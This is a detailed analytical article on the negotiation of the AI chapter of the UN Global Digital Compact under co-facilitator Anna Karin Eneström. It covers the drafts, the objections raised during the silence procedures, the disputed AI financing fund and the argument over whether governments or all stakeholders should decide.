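# Disputes over the AI provisions of the UN Global Digital Compact negotiated under Anna Karin Eneström

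## What the Compact says about AI and how it was negotiated

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement on digital technology among the 193 member states of the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as Annex I of a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future (the Pact). The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and artificial intelligence. Anna Karin Eneström, then Sweden's ambassador to the UN, led the negotiation throughout, first with Rwanda's ambassador and then with Zambia's.

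CircleID's commentary on the talks, *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates*, calls the Compact a "non-binding agreement". States neither sign nor ratify it, and no court can enforce it. When they write "we commit", as they do throughout the text, they make a political promise that other governments can later remind them of.

### The AI chapter

AI is the last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. In the adopted text, states promise to "govern artificial intelligence in the public interest" and to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems. These commitments are mostly general, but the Compact also contains specific provisions, beginning with two new institutions.

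States committed to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with balanced geographic representation, to assess the evidence on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also committed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and "all relevant stakeholders" would meet alongside existing UN conferences. They left open how large the Panel should be, who should pick its members and how often the Dialogue should meet. To settle these terms, they asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats during the seventy-ninth session, which had just begun.

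The Compact then covers AI capacity building, which means helping countries obtain the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. States encourage partnerships that would train people and widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power, and they promise to promote cooperation on affordable computing for developing countries. To fund capacity building, they ask the UN Secretary-General to draw up "innovative voluntary financing options", wording that replaced an earlier draft's plan for a global AI fund. They also call on standards organisations to work together on interoperable AI standards, meaning technical rules that work across borders and products.

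The Compact's wording on AI varies in strength. States "commit" to the Panel and the Dialogue but only "encourage" the capacity-building partnerships, and on standards they "call on" others to act. A few AI provisions appear outside the AI chapter. For example, states list open AI models among the digital public goods they want to support, and they call on technology companies to counter harm from AI-generated content through methods such as labelling and watermarking.

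The Compact applies only "in the non-military domain", a phrase that appears in the preamble without a definition. This excludes AI weapons and other military uses. Kiki Fong Lim, a participant in a mailing-list thread started by Alexander (2024), traced the phrase to the second revision, where it qualified four passages on capacity building and similar activities. Lim noted that the third revision moved it to the preamble, where it limits the whole document. Lim also asked whether "national security interests" would count as military, which the adopted text does not specify.

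### What a co-facilitator can decide

When the General Assembly wants to negotiate a text, its President usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, often one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chair the meetings, set the calendar, collect proposals and turn them into drafts. Only member states can adopt the text, and when they aim for consensus, as they did here, a determined objection from one large group can block a paragraph.

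Drafting still gives the two ambassadors influence. When they issued their first revision, the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, thanked them for cutting the text from more than 70 pages to 13 "without much alteration of the substance". The longer text was presumably a compilation of everyone's amendments, since the first draft ran to only 17 pages. The ambassadors had to choose what to cut, and the G77 was evidently content with their choices at that point.

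It is less clear how much of the wording was Eneström's own. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), a digest from the German internet registry, attributes the drafting to the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, working on behalf of the co-facilitators. The digest was written by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an internet-policy scholar and critic of the process, and it misdates the first draft by about four weeks. It is therefore better evidence of what people around the talks believed than of who wrote the drafts. Whoever wrote them, the ambassadors sent them out under their own names. Eneström and her partners are therefore responsible for what each draft proposed, for the timetable, and for the decision to seek agreement when they did, but much less responsible for what governments then refused.

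Eneström's first partner was Claver Gatete of Rwanda. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, dates their appointment to October 2022. Chola Milambo of Zambia replaced Gatete in October 2023, so Eneström was the only one of the three to take part in both the consultations and the negotiation.

In the spring of 2023, Eneström and Gatete told UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that they had tried to make the consultations "as inclusive, transparent, and meaningful as possible" (*Remarks on the ongoing process of the UN Global Digital Compact*). The following February, Eneström addressed a working group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and expressed hope for an agreement that "promotes development and equality" and helps countries share the benefits of digital technology while containing its dangers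 (*Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact*, 2024). AI, which was advancing fast, was the only technology Eneström singled out by name. Eneström also said the Compact should build on existing forums without duplicating them. Companies, civil society and engineers would be consulted, but "the negotiation will be conducted with Member States". The co-facilitators committed only to "explore ways" to keep the others engaged.

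### From consultations to a third revision

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in 2021. Eneström and Gatete spent the first half of 2023 on consultations, including eight thematic sessions, one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. They issued their assessment on 1 September. On AI, they reported a need for "a common understanding of the risks" and interest in various forms of regulation, standards and guardrails, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators of Global Digital Compact process issue assessment from deep dives* (2023) and the fuller record on the same site. In a letter that the United Nations (2024) published the following April, the co-facilitators counted over 550 written contributions on behalf of more than 6,000 entities.

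Eneström and Milambo circulated the zero draft (the UN's term for a first negotiating text) on 1 April 2024. It already included the Scientific Panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Delegations went through it on 2 and 3 May, and the first revision (Rev.1) followed on 15 May. According to IISD (2024), which reports on UN negotiations, delegations read Rev.1 section by section on 6 and 7 June. The second revision (Rev.2) came out on 26 June, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024).

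In a letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo had told delegations that they wanted consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's July meeting on its development goals, and had kept 3 July free for further talks "if required". After the 3 July session, they moved to close the negotiations.

### The silence procedure

On Friday 12 July the co-facilitators sent the third revision (Rev.3) to member states under a silence procedure. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, told its community that any state could object until 15:00 New York time on Tuesday 16 July, and that if none did, the text would count as agreed. An objection, known as "breaking silence", reopens only the passages that the objecting state names. The General Assembly began using the method during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024).

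The method requires governments that cannot accept a paragraph to object quickly, and it gives those that merely dislike one a reason to keep quiet. In this case, the period for objecting included a weekend, and the G77 had to coordinate more than 130 countries within it.

The attempt failed, as Chris Disspain, who works in the domain-name industry, told an ICANN mailing list 45 minutes after the deadline. His *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (2024) lists objectors but ends the list with "and others". The co-facilitators had published neither Rev.3 nor the objections to it. Two days after Disspain's report, Veni Markovski of ICANN told the same mailing list that the objectors' names were "not public information". On 19 July a group of civil society organisations complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that Rev.3 was the first revision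 to stay unpublished. The UN put Rev.3 online later, after a leak.

The available information about the objectors therefore comes from people close to the talks. Besides Disspain and the DENIC digest, the accounts from that summer are *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), a blog analysis of the negotiation, and *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024), a report for the development news site Devex. None of the four is presented as complete.

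| Objector to Rev.3 | Disspain | DENIC | Surasky | Lynch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | named | named | named | named |
| G77 | named | named | named | |
| Russia | named | named | | named |
| European Union or its members | "EC" | named | named | |
| Australia and New Zealand | named | named | named | |
| Canada | named | | named | |
| China | | with the G77 | | named |
| United Kingdom | named | | | |
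| India | named | | | |

The United States, Russia, the G77 and the EU can fairly safely be counted among those that objected to the draft, although the four accounts may share some sources. One reader asked whether Disspain's "EC" meant the European Commission or Ecuador; the other accounts suggest it meant the EU. China is the least certain of the large powers. Lynch lists it among the governments that rejected the draft, but the DENIC digest counts it with the G77, so it may have objected only through the group. More than ten states objected, according to both DENIC and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024).

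### Which objections concerned AI

It is harder to tell which of these governments objected to the AI paragraphs. On 17 July Veni Markovski listed passages that states had challenged, all of them on internet governance or follow-up to the Compact. But Markovski was reporting on texts that mattered to ICANN, so the list is weak evidence that the AI paragraphs went unchallenged. According to Surasky, the paragraphs under renegotiation were those on internet governance, those on follow-up, and the AI provisions in paragraphs 49 to 56, including those on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Surasky says this information arrived "indirectly".

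The best evidence about a particular government concerns the United States. Lynch obtained a confidential American paper, shared with other member states, which called any proposals for new "processes, panels, funds, partnership, and/or mechanisms" premature until it was clearer what existing UN agencies could not do about AI. A diplomatic source told Lynch that states were "heavily" litigating the Panel and the Dialogue. Kleinwächter describes a similar complaint "from a Western perspective" in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), that the chapters on AI, data and follow-up would create new institutions and processes. The American paper probably shows what Washington disliked about the AI chapter, but Lynch does not say that it was the objection that broke silence. None of these accounts ties the objections of Russia, China or the G77 to a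 specific AI paragraph.

The drafts offer a check that does not depend on anyone's contacts. The AI chapter in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) differs in substance from the adopted Compact in only two places. States removed a clause under which the Panel's work could inform the Dialogue, and they rewrote paragraph 62, on financing. That paragraph is outside the range Surasky gives, so either Surasky's list was incomplete or the August talks went beyond the passages that states had formally reopened. Both new institutions survived, so if the United States broke silence to stop them, it gave way within six weeks.

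### Rev.4 and adoption

Only member states took part in the talks that followed, apart from a round of short public statements on 22 August that DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) describes as "rather uneventful". The fourth revision (Rev.4), dated 27 August, went out under a second silence procedure with a deadline of 29 August, which states also broke. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that this time Russia and members of the G77, including India, Eritrea and Iran, objected, mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

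Instead of trying a third time, Eneström and Milambo softened the language on shutdowns, changed one word in another paragraph, and passed a text dated 6 September to the President of the General Assembly, urging governments to accept it. In *Latest on GDC*, a thread opened by Alexander (2024), Justin Fair of the US State Department confirmed that only two paragraphs had changed since Rev.4 and added that most delegations did not want to reopen the draft. Neither paragraph was about AI, so governments had in practice settled the AI chapter by late August. The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September despite a last-minute Russian amendment to the Pact.

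The co-facilitators' job ended when they handed over the text, and Eneström is not responsible for how governments carried it out. The Compact assigned the next stage to new co-facilitators. In January 2026, the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) opened by thanking the chairs of the first consultations on the Global Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

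## Who should pay for AI capacity in developing countries

The financing clause changed in every draft of the Compact. It began as a plan for a global AI fund with $100 million at launch and ended as a request for a report on financing options. Governments broadly agreed that poorer countries needed help with AI, but disagreed about who should pay, whether the UN needed a new fund, and on what terms the owners of the technology should share it.

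### From a fund to a list of options

Ambassador Milambo presented the fund to delegations on 5 April 2024. In Digital Watch's machine-made transcript, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), Milambo described "a dedicated global fund" open to public, private and philanthropic contributors. Under the United Nations zero draft, the fund would build good data sets, support computing capacity, train people, and promote uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals. Its computing support would help countries apply existing AI models to local data, which takes far less hardware than training a large model from scratch.

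| Text | What the Secretary-General was to do | Sum and deadline | Expected source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft (April 2024) | Set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies | "Target" of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Voluntary public, private and philanthropic contributions |
| Rev.1 (May) | Set up the same fund | "Initial amount" of $100 million at launch in 2025 | As before |
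| Rev.2 (June) | Set up a Global Fund for AI | No sum; progress report within 12 months | Public, private and philanthropic contributors |
| Rev.3 (July) | Develop "innovative financing options", by invitation | No sum; options due in the 2024–25 session | "Particularly" business and philanthropy |
| Adopted text (September) | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options", by request | No sum; options due in the 2024–25 session | "Particularly" business and philanthropy |

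Rev.1 of the United Nations draft did not weaken the fund, and its description of the $100 million as an "initial amount" even suggested that more would follow. Eneström and Milambo first weakened the fund in Rev.2, by removing both the sum and the launch date. Contributions had always been voluntary, so the change relieved no government of an obligation to pay, but the G77 lost the one figure against which it could later have measured donors' contributions. Rev.2 also replaced the fund's list of tasks with a general aim of bridging "AI divides".

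Two weeks later, in Rev.3, the co-facilitators dropped the instruction to create a fund and only invited Guterres to develop options for the General Assembly to consider. They also changed the preceding sentence, which in Rev.2 had encouraged "increased public and private investment", to seek funding particularly from the private sector and philanthropy. Of these changes, the loss of the fund hurt developing countries most, because the text no longer instructed anyone to create an institution.

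The August talks restored part of what Rev.3 had taken out. In the adopted United Nations text, states "request" the options from Secretary-General Guterres, which in UN usage is an instruction. The options also had to take account of a Global Fund on AI, which had been recommended by his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts. In return, the options had to be voluntary and complement existing UN funds, and Guterres had to consult potential contributors while drawing them up. The word "voluntary" ruled out a compulsory levy on technology companies, which could have counted as an "innovative" option under Rev.3.

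The G77 seems to have accepted the donors' conditions in exchange for getting the fund mentioned again. Both the G77 and the United States had objected to Rev.3, which is consistent with such a trade, but the drafts do not show who asked for which words.

### What developing countries asked for

The G77 made its case a year before anyone drafted a fund. In the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), a Cuban diplomat told Eneström and Gatete that developing countries needed AI to grow but were still paying for their recovery from the pandemic. The diplomat cited a UN estimate that AI might be adding $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Countries without fast connections and trained people would see little of that, so the group asked for help building capacity and for "preferential access" to advanced technologies. It also wanted an end to "discriminatory restrictions",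 a phrase broad enough to cover export controls.

China made a similar request at a United Nations consultation in February 2024, asking for technology transfer, infrastructure, training and "financial resources" for developing countries, according to a machine-generated summary. Other members of the group had different priorities. Colombia argued that developing countries supply vast amounts of data but lack the infrastructure to store and profit from it, and wanted the gains shared more fairly. Bangladesh suggested paying individuals for their personal data. A fund for training and computing would have done more to meet China's request than Colombia's or Bangladesh's.

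Responding on behalf of the G77 that April, Uganda welcomed the zero draft's AI proposals as "a good basis". Its main complaint was about "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, training and technology that countries need to keep their commitments. The G77 argued that developing countries would struggle to meet the draft's many targets without this support, and wanted it written into every objective.

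Uganda was much sharper about technology transfer. The zero draft referred to "voluntary" transfer "on mutually agreed terms", meaning that the owner of a technology may refuse to share it or may set a price. The G77 called these caveats excessive and "unacceptable", and said they went beyond the UN's 2030 development agenda. Eneström and Milambo dropped "voluntary" in Rev.1 but put "on mutually agreed terms" in three places instead of one. The adopted Compact has a new principle on means of implementation, as the G77 had wanted, but that principle also includes "on mutually agreed terms".

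The AI chapter itself contains no promise to transfer technology. The closest provision encourages partnerships to share open AI models and other resources. Open models avoid part of the dispute because anyone can download them without negotiating with the owner, but they are of limited use to a country that lacks the computers to run them or the people to adapt them.

The South Centre, a Geneva-based think tank of developing countries, took a milder position than the G77. Its *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024) welcomed Rev.3 and called for "sustained financing", but did not ask for the fund to be restored. It focused on intellectual property, which Rev.2 had added to the data chapter as something for the law to protect. The South Centre wanted this reference deleted, but states kept it. It also wanted the Compact to encourage copyright exceptions for research,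 teaching across borders and preservation.

### Why donors resisted a new fund

Delegations raised doubts about the fund on the day Milambo presented it. The Digital Watch report of the session describes interest in the fund, but also requests for more information on its "added value and funding implications". Delegations preferred to strengthen existing bodies rather than create new ones that might duplicate them. The report does not name the governments that had these doubts, so it does not show whether the EU, Japan or the United Kingdom shared them.

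The position of the United States is clearer. According to the confidential paper that Lynch obtained, Washington considered proposals for new funds premature. It is reasonable to ask what existing agencies cannot do before creating a new fund. The UN already had a Joint SDG Fund with a "digital window" to pay for digital projects, and several UN agencies ran AI training. A new fund would need its own staff, board and rules, and it might draw on the same aid budgets as existing funds.

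There is also a practical argument for "mutually agreed terms". Private companies own most of the leading AI models and chip designs, so a government that promised to transfer them would be promising property it doesn't own. It could buy licences or subsidise access, but then countries would again be arguing about public money.

Some donors had other priorities. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand at the United Nations consultation in February, listed human rights, decision-making shared with non-governmental groups, and inclusion as its three priorities. Inclusion covered internet connections and digital skills in the poorest countries, so these governments accepted the need for both. The summary of the speech doesn't mention money or a fund.

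The co-facilitators did not divide along North-South lines. Eneström, the ambassador of Sweden, a donor country, sent out three successive drafts that included the fund. The drafts reflected what she and Milambo thought governments might accept and were not a Swedish offer to pay.

### The campaign for public money

Civil society groups from developing countries thought even the G77 was asking for too little. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network of such groups, addressed the co-facilitators about Rev.1 on 21 May 2024. It argued that public financing was "key" to digital infrastructure, and that technology transfer would work only if intellectual property rules were loose enough for local firms to master what they received (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2024). It also wanted countries to be free to protect young digital industries from foreign competition.

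Rev.3 moved in the opposite direction. Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of the Indian organisation IT for Change spoke for the Forum at the co-facilitators' online consultation on 22 August. IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024) lists five gaps, the first of which is "silence on development financing stimulus".

The only response visible in the drafts came five days later in Rev.4, which restored the reference to a fund but set no target for public spending on AI. The adopted Compact calls on governments to give more of their development aid to digital and data projects but sets no figure, so "silence" is a little too strong a word. Rev.3 had aimed for a 50 per cent increase in financing for development data. That target disappeared after the Forum had complained, and the adopted text promises only to "scale up predictable financing".

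Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* made the fullest argument against relying on private investment. Its main evidence comes from mobile internet. By 2023, about 5 per cent of the world's population lived outside the reach of a mobile broadband network, but another 38 per cent lived within reach of one and did not use it. As companies extended networks across Africa between 2014 and 2020, the number of Africans in this second group rose, and many people still could not afford to use the networks.

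The essay also cites Meta's release of an AI translation model covering 200 languages, 54 of them African. Models from two smaller organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, did better in several of those languages, but according to the essay, investors still withdrew from local firms. Bot Populi therefore wanted aid money, publicly owned computing power, and a compulsory "digital development tax" on large platform companies, which Guterres had proposed as a way to pay for internet access.

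The mobile figures support only part of this. They also show that private investment had brought coverage to about 95 per cent of people, and that the remaining obstacle was largely cost. That is a good argument for subsidising users but a weaker one for a UN fund, since a national government or a development bank could pay the same subsidy. The tax had no chance once states had added the word "voluntary".

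### The 2025 proposal

Guterres delivered the options on 2 July 2025, about two months before the end of the session in which they were due. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) revives the fund with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the $100 million in the zero draft. Shared equally, the original $100 million would have come to about $1.1 million for each of the 92 member states that the UN counts as least developed, landlocked developing or small island countries.

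The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity. Countries in tier 0 have little computing power, few specialists, unreliable electricity and usually no national AI strategy. Those in tier 4 develop their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and try to move a group of countries up to tier 1 within two to four years. To reach tier 1, they would need a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries' work. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

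Guterres largely sided with the developing countries on the donors' main objection. He repeated the advisory body's judgement that no existing global fund had the scale or mandate for the task. The Joint SDG Fund had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay governments directly. Other promises were large but uncertain. An African summit had resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but several such announcements named no clear source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

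Guterres also challenged the Compact's emphasis on private investors. In tiers 0 and 1, the report finds, returns are often too low and too risky to attract enough private capital, and schemes that mix public and private money become workable only after a country has reached the minimum. "Public investment is essential," he concluded. This is close to what the G77 and the Forum had been arguing, but he also took seriously the donors' worry about duplication. Alongside the fund, he proposed a platform where funders could compare plans and avoid paying for the same projects, and a service to match countries with donated computing time, data and training.

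The report is less convincing on where the money would come from. Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. The other options include:

- **Donations from technology companies.** A group of large platforms would give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion, they would need $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one.
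- **Bonds.** Investors would provide money immediately and donor governments would repay them over many years. The model is a scheme that nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years.
- **Debt swaps.** Creditor governments would cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

Guterres compared the company donations to an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, a similar scheme would take more than seven years to reach the bottom of the range for the AI fund. The bonds depend on legally binding government pledges for 10 to 20 years. They would bring public spending forward without replacing it, and would require a firmer commitment than donors had accepted in the Compact.

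The Compact required states only to consider the options. The G77 welcomed the report in January 2026 and asked again for finance and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, it listed "operationalizing" the voluntary options as one of four priorities. By then the group had stopped contesting the word "voluntary", at least on funding. The Forum had not softened its position, and before the same meeting it and another network of developing-country groups called on the Dialogue to redress injustices in how AI was being developed, Third World Network reported.

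A year after Guterres proposed $1 billion to $3 billion, the G77 was asking governments to put the options into operation, so there was probably no fund paying for projects yet. The July statement names no donor or pledge, though governments may have offered money since.

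## Whether governments or all stakeholders should decide

Most of the argument over who should decide concerned the internet. The argument also covered AI because the Compact included both subjects and the UN negotiated both in the same way. Internet engineers usually work through a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society, academics and technical experts make decisions alongside governments, but the UN works through an intergovernmental process, in which states decide and at most consult everyone else.

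### The engineers' letter

On 1 July 2024, five days after Rev.2 came out, a group of engineers published *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today* (2024) counts 39 signatories. They included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Appelquist, Baron and colleagues' *Open Letter from IETF Re*, a copy with the signatures, also lists former chairs of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's standards. All signed as individuals. They addressed the letter to Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, rather than to Eneström and Milambo, which fits the belief that the envoy's office was doing the drafting.

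The engineers argued that the internet has no centre of control because it consists of separate networks that each join for their own reasons. Volunteers in open bodies such as the IETF agree on the shared technical rules by consensus, and the engineers credited this arrangement with the internet's spread. They accepted that governments had to deal with abuse, but thought some governments were trying to impose a hierarchy on technical matters. They wrote that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance".

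They did not name a paragraph that did this, and neither did their *Press Release* (2024), so the charge is hard to check against the drafts. Cerf made a narrower version of the charge in heise online's *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization of network governance*. He thought stronger state supervision was almost inevitable because the Compact called on states to adopt rules in many areas. He wanted to keep these rules from accidentally damaging global connectivity and the free flow of information. This worry is more convincing than that of a government takeover, since a rule with a good purpose, such as protecting children, can still break something in the network.

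The engineers also objected to the process, writing that everyone outside government had "only weak ways to participate" apart from "some high-level consultations". Others had been making that complaint for more than a year and had given more evidence for it.

### Complaints about access

In May 2023, 35 civil society organisations wrote to Eneström and Gatete about the ambassadors' thematic sessions, or "deep dives". ARTICLE 19's *UN* (2023) reproduces the letter. The groups thanked the ambassadors for trying to run a multistakeholder process, but objected to the shortening of each remaining session from six hours to three, which the ambassadors had justified by saying that earlier sessions finished early. Civil society speakers had mostly spoken near the end, often around the fourth hour, so they lost the most. At the session on human rights online on 8 May, some organisations with confirmed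 speaking slots never got to speak, and many other speakers had to stop after three minutes. The groups also could not tell how the organisers chose speakers.

They did not mention AI, but the AI session was one of the four still to come. Unless the ambassadors changed their minds, it too ran for half the time first planned.

By July 2024 the complaints were more about secrecy than speaking time. Rev.3 invited civil society and others to "endorse the Compact", and the signatories of the ECNL brief asked how they could endorse a text that only states had negotiated. They wanted open consultation before states created any new body, and cited four paragraphs of Rev.3 that failed to provide for it. Three of these, including the one on financing, are in the AI chapter. The signatories also feared that digital policy would move to New York, where the UN gives civil society less access than they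 were used to elsewhere.

In August, the Canadian internet registry CIRA and 18 other registries and internet companies added that they could not tell how their contributions had affected any draft. They also complained about the timing of consultations. A United Nations notice shows that the stakeholder session on 21 June ran from 10:00 to 11:30 a.m. in New York, so it began at 11 p.m. for the Japanese signatories and 2 a.m. for the one from New Zealand.

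### The Global Digital Justice Forum's rejoinder

On 15 August the Global Digital Justice Forum replied to the engineers. It valued their work on the internet but considered their concerns "misplaced and alarmist". It pointed out that Rev.3 already told governments to work with companies, civil society and the technical community. It also argued that governments have a duty to secure everyone's access to the digital economy, because the market had failed to do so. The Forum thought the open, "bottom-up" internet that the engineers wanted to protect was more an aspiration than a reality, since a few large platforms had already centralised much of the online world.

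The Forum exaggerated when it said half the world was offline. Milambo's figure that September was 2.6 billion people, or about a third. That is still a large failure, and the Forum's point about the platforms does not depend on the number.

The two sides were closer on process than the word "alarmist" suggests, because the Forum also wanted "much deeper consultation". The engineers mainly feared governments, while the Forum was more worried about large technology companies. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, a member of the Forum, told Bot Populi that loosely run multistakeholder processes had let these companies capture the bodies that make the rules. If so, opening the process to everyone would favour the organisations that could afford to send the most representatives.

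Bot Populi also reported that Cerf was "backtracking" and had endorsed Rev.3, which is an overstatement. On 19 August Cerf, as chair of the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's open annual meeting on internet policy, wrote to Eneström and Milambo. In that letter, Internet Governance Forum (2024), Cerf and Carol Roach, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, found "much to support" in Rev.3 and praised the ambassadors' good faith. But they worried that its follow-up paragraphs would create "a parallel track" of UN digital meetings, and asked states to change them. Cerf did not withdraw the July letter, but had moved from general alarm to specific requests and was now writing for an institution whose role Rev.3 reaffirmed.

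### The case for putting states first

Governments that wanted states to decide had little reason to write open letters, since the UN's procedure already gave them most of what they wanted. Their best argument is that only governments can pass laws and raise taxes, and that in principle they answer to whole populations, whereas a company answers to its owners and an engineer may answer to nobody. Zambia's vote also counts as much as the United States' in the General Assembly, so a country whose firms and experts rarely attend technical meetings may have more influence there than in a forum open to all.

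Supporters of a greater role for governments gained a little in the closed talks of August 2024. According to DNSRF, Rev.4 restored a single use of "enhanced cooperation", a phrase internet specialists disliked because it could justify new intergovernmental bodies on internet policy. Rev.4 also replaced the statement that internet governance "must remain" global with one that it would "continue to be" global.

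The same draft is evidence against leaving everything to states. In the passage on restricting internet access, negotiators removed the requirements of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination, and asked only that restrictions follow national legislation and comply with international law. Governments loosened a limit on their own power, and the people it was meant to protect had no part in the negotiations.

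The Compact did not settle the dispute in principle. Its drafts said everyone should take part "within their respective roles and responsibilities", which can be read as leaving technical standards to engineers or as leaving the decisions to governments.

### How much of the dispute was about AI

The engineers' letter does not mention AI, and their main evidence does not apply well to it. Open standards bodies have kept the internet working for decades, but no comparable community runs the leading AI models. A few companies build them and decide who may use them. The engineers' premise that there is no centre of control is therefore much weaker for AI, though their complaint about participation applies to the whole Compact.

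The Forum mentioned AI governance only twice in its rejoinder, but its worry about corporate power applies better to AI than to the internet's technical layer. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch, another Forum member, argued in the Bot Populi collection that AI services, unlike chocolate eggs with toys inside, had reached the public without safety rules. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, also in the Forum, disliked the Compact's emphasis on AI because she thought it put resources for AI ahead of more basic inequalities.

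CIRA and its co-signatories objected to the number of new UN-led initiatives in every draft. They did not name AI either, but two of the largest initiatives were the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Civil society made the most direct argument, asking for a say in designing those bodies before states created them.

In a later essay on Rev.4, Bot Populi noted that the Compact opened the Global Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders" without saying who counted as relevant or how to choose them, a problem neither side had solved. Without rules for this, the essay argued, well-connected groups could capture AI governance as they had captured internet governance. This seems right, and it applies equally to a process that governments run, since they would choose whom to invite.

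### Eneström's answer

Eneström defended the process at a public event on 19 September 2024, three days before the Summit. The transcript, Carnegie Council's *Unlocking Cooperation*, records her calling it "a truly inclusive process" and citing the deep dives, which she said had drawn 500, 600 or 700 participants. She said companies, civil society and UN agencies had been "on equal footing with the Member States". Milambo agreed that the process had been inclusive and transparent, but also called it difficult.

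The attendance figures are plausible, and Eneström had some outside support. Grynspan (2024) credited both ambassadors with a "spirit of openness and inclusion" in *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology's informal discussion*, but she heads a UN agency and was speaking in March, before the first draft existed.

The claim of "equal footing" is harder to defend, even for the deep dives, which the 35 groups had complained about. Anyone could register, but some people who registered could not speak. According to ARTICLE 19, the organisers of the human rights session had given notable preference to states, UN agencies and companies.

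After the deep dives, other groups were not on an equal footing with governments. Once the negotiation began, they could address the ambassadors but not bargain over the text. The public sessions of June and August 2024 lasted 90 minutes each, so each had time for at most 45 speakers at two minutes apiece, the limit DNSRF reports for August. Some speakers were fairly content. A representative of CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, welcomed "positive developments" in the draft on 22 August. But states alone decided what to do with the comments. Gaballa (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, wrote for the Internet Society that governments had finished the Compact "with limited input from other stakeholders".

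Eneström's best evidence is in the text itself. ICANN, a persistent critic, acknowledged three concessions in the zero draft. The ambassadors had left out an intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Forum, which many in the technical community saw as a rival to the IGF, recognised the technical community as a separate stakeholder, and expressed support for the IGF. ICANN also thought Rev.3's internet chapter was better than earlier versions, but regretted that the drafters had not used more of the experts' contributions.

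So the 2023 consultations probably shaped the Compact, and the concessions were already in the text three months before the engineers published their letter. But all three concessions were about the internet. The critics got no comparable concession on AI, and the Panel and the Dialogue stayed in every draft. One change that ICANN's community could welcome may even have made the IGF less useful for AI, by weakening its claim to discuss the subject. Earlier drafts had described the IGF as a place to discuss "public policy issues related to the Internet", and Rev.3 narrowed this to "Internet governance issues". The ECNL signatories objected because the IGF had always covered more than that.

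Eneström's description is fair if "inclusive" means that many people could attend and some of them influenced the first draft, but misleading if it means that they shared in the decisions. She was more accurate earlier, in February 2024, when she told the telecommunications union that the negotiation would be with member states.

### Russia's amendment

Like civil society, Russia said that the negotiators had shut it out, but it wanted the UN to affirm that governments decide.

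On 20 September, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria submitted amendment A/79/L.3, which would have added a paragraph to the Pact after paragraph 17 (United Nations, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). It said that an "intergovernmental decision-making process" drives the UN, and that the organisation must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. The amendment also called on the UN to avoid duplicating work.

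The paragraph would have gone into the Pact, so it would not have changed the Compact's AI chapter. But governments could later have cited its line on decision-making to keep companies and civil society out of new UN bodies, and its line on duplication to argue that the Panel and the Dialogue were unnecessary. The United States and the internet registries had also worried about duplication, for quite different reasons.

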